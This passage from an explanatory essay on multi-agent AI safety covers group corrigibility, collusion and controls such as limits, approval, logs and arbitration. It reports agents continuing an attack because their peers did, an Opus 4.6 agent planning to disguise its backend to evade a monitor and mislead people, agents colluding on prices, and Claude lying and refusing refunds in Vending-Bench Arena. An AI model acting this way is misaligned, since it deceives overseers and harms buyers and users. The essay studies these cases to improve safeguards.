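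Groups of agents may be harder to correct than single ones. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a group need not have the safety properties of its members. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training models to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to other agents.

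An agent that readily goes along with the group may therefore accept a loss gracefully in one setting and take part in wrongdoing in another. Training this readiness away is also risky. Anderson warns that an agent made more resistant to manipulation by other agents may hold more tightly to its current goal and become less corrigible.

The main reply to these worries is that mutual sabotage was worse for every user, even though the agents that fought were following their orders. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where agents work badly together. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2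 if both take the beach road.

Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. Each car then does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beach road instead, the average would rise to 4, but its passenger would get only 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent serves its principal perfectly, the principals can end up arbitrarily far below the best result available to them. Like the passenger on the beach road, the losers of the bake-off took a loss that made a better overall result possible, and they got nothing in return.

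People had little control over the fighting either. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust backend report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. This would also have misled a person checking the server. People can inspect and reverse the result of an open benchmark much more easily than the result of such a fight.

A binding agreement always takes some control away from an individual user. Tom's agent could not rely on the 02:00 promise if Maya could cancel it at 01:59. It is much more worrying if Maya and Tom both want to change the deal and their agents stick to it anyway. An agreement can prevent any one user from cancelling it alone and still end when all the users, or the owner of the machine, say so.

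Both camps could accept a smaller agreement, in which the agents stop, leave everything as it is and ask the people concerned. Many of the truces in Anthropic's experiment ended with such a request. Stopping requires much less authority than competing because the user can undo it later. But it works only if every agent stops. In the runs that ended in passivity, the one agent that had not stopped was left with the server. So agents must be able to make and keep some promises to each other even to refer a dispute to their users.

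In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) describe a hundred fishing boats setting out from a harbour. When a warning about whales comes over the radio, ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They recommend investing as much in the conditions under which agents meet, including enforcement, as in the good behaviour of each agent.

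An agent that waits for a person can also lose the resource it is negotiating over. If a token budget expires overnight, Maya's agent may have to settle before she wakes up, preferably on terms that leave both users something.

Models also differ in how they decide whether to stop. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents software repairs that they could not complete correctly without changing a protected test file. Some agents saw what their peers had done, and some received a forged authorisation. Claude Fable 5.1 considered what its permission covered and where any claim came from. Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated peer behaviour and claims of authorisation as security matters. GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored its peers' example but engaged with messages that seemed to come from someone with authority over it. An agent like Sol might resist a rival's arguments but still give way to a note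 forged in its user's name.

### When the users gain and outsiders pay

The three to eight sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on price floors by the third round, or matched prices through the public listings board when they had no private channel. None abandoned its instructions, and every seller's user stood to gain. Asking users for consent might have prevented the bake-off, but it would not help here, because the buyers are the ones who lose and nobody would ask them.

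Suppose competition would have brought the price down to 11, but the sellers agree on 15. If buyers still take 100 units, they pay the sellers 400 more. Any buyer who values the goods at 13 doesn't buy, which benefits nobody.

Agents that keep their promises make collusion worse. Human cartels often break up because their members are tempted to undercut one another, but agents that honour unenforced agreements would be more dependable members. Developers who train agents to keep their word therefore also have to teach them which promises not to make.

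*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes explicit collusion from tacit collusion, in which sellers only react to each other's prices, and from collusion through hidden signals. Anthropic's agents colluded explicitly when they had the private channel and tacitly when they had only the listings board, so banning private messages is not enough to prevent collusion. The report cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

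A company usually profits when its agent colludes, so it has little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that a marketplace require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning, watch for prices that move together, and suspend the agents involved. Anderson doubts that using another model to penalise bad behaviour during training will solve the problem, because models are under pressure to do it more subtly as long as it earns a high reward.

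Training can also lead agents to form cartels. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had trained it to resist adversarial agents. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8. Training an agent to protect its user from adversarial agents may therefore lead it to cheat others.

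Users may be held responsible for such behaviour even if they never asked for it. Baker McKenzie describes a recent California law that prevents defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Limits, approval and arbitration

Designers have proposed several ways to keep agreements within bounds. Reid and colleagues list many controls that "could in principle" help and leave the choice to each organisation. They did not test the controls.

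The simplest safeguard is to limit what an agent may give away. Maya could let her agent concede up to four of the night's ten hours. But if Tom's agent must keep at least five, no deal can satisfy both limits, and both users get the disagreement outcome.

Limits can also change during a negotiation. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises partway through several days of bargaining that it meant $10,000. It corrects the figure, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The software that carries out the agent's commitments should therefore check the limit when the agent commits. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, but people still represent the suppliers, so this does not test two agents with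 set limits bargaining with each other.

A second proposal is to ask the user before anything irreversible. Reid and colleagues recommend that a principal approve high-value commitments, that both agents first restate the terms in a fixed format, and that a deal take effect only after a period in which either principal can intervene. For a contest, that period has to end before the test starts. If the Go user could cancel after seeing the result, only the winner would have reason to stay in the agreement. A useful request for approval would include who chose the measure, since the proposer may have slanted it, how likely the agent thinks it is to win, and what happens if the user refuses.

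Approval takes time, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, handling low-risk and reversible actions automatically, and adding known bad requests to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did not run a version of the server experiment in which users could veto the contest, so it is unclear how often they would have vetoed it or whether they would have chosen better than their agents.

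Records would make disputes easier to settle. Reid and colleagues propose a shared, tamper-evident log in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the organisation to the entry's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. The ledgers Wei and colleagues tested recorded one assistant's promises. A log of contests would also have to show each user what their agent had agreed to and who had approved it, and such a log remains untested.

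The owner of the resource can also decide in advance how to settle conflicts. *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for agents with several users, gives a mediating model a ranking of the users that it may not change. If a user with authority 10 wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and a user with authority 4 wants "Best regards", the model follows the first user's request and defers the second's. Priority orders have better experimental support than the other proposals, since the merge-queue agents did much better once they knew the release manager's order. On Anthropic's server, an owner could have prevented the agents' conflict by choosing one language before work began.

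Models may not apply such a ranking reliably by themselves. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether a model can work out from users' roles whose instructions to accept and who may see confidential data. Reid and colleagues cite its finding that models become much worse at withholding information over long interactions. Having ordinary software enforce the owner's decisions would be safer.

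A ranking does not help when users have equal standing. The owner could instead set quotas or prices, or pause everyone when total use becomes too high. Reid and colleagues want the shared system to enforce such limits, because a company whose agents hold back voluntarily soon loses out to companies whose agents do not. An enforced limit can still be a poor one. The agents in Huang and colleagues' fishing experiment chose limits far below what the lake could sustain. An owner who knows the resource might choose better ones. For disputes that remain, Reid and colleagues suggest naming arbitrators and agreeing on standards of evidence beforehand.

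An owner's rules may also override a user's permission. In a case that Baker McKenzie describes, a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent had used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing. A US district court provisionally rejected the argument that users' right to access the marketplace automatically extended to the agent. The court ordered a stop to the agent's activity, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

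But owners are not always neutral. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may earn more when its sellers keep prices high, so buyers would be safer if a regulator could also see the price records the marketplace sees.
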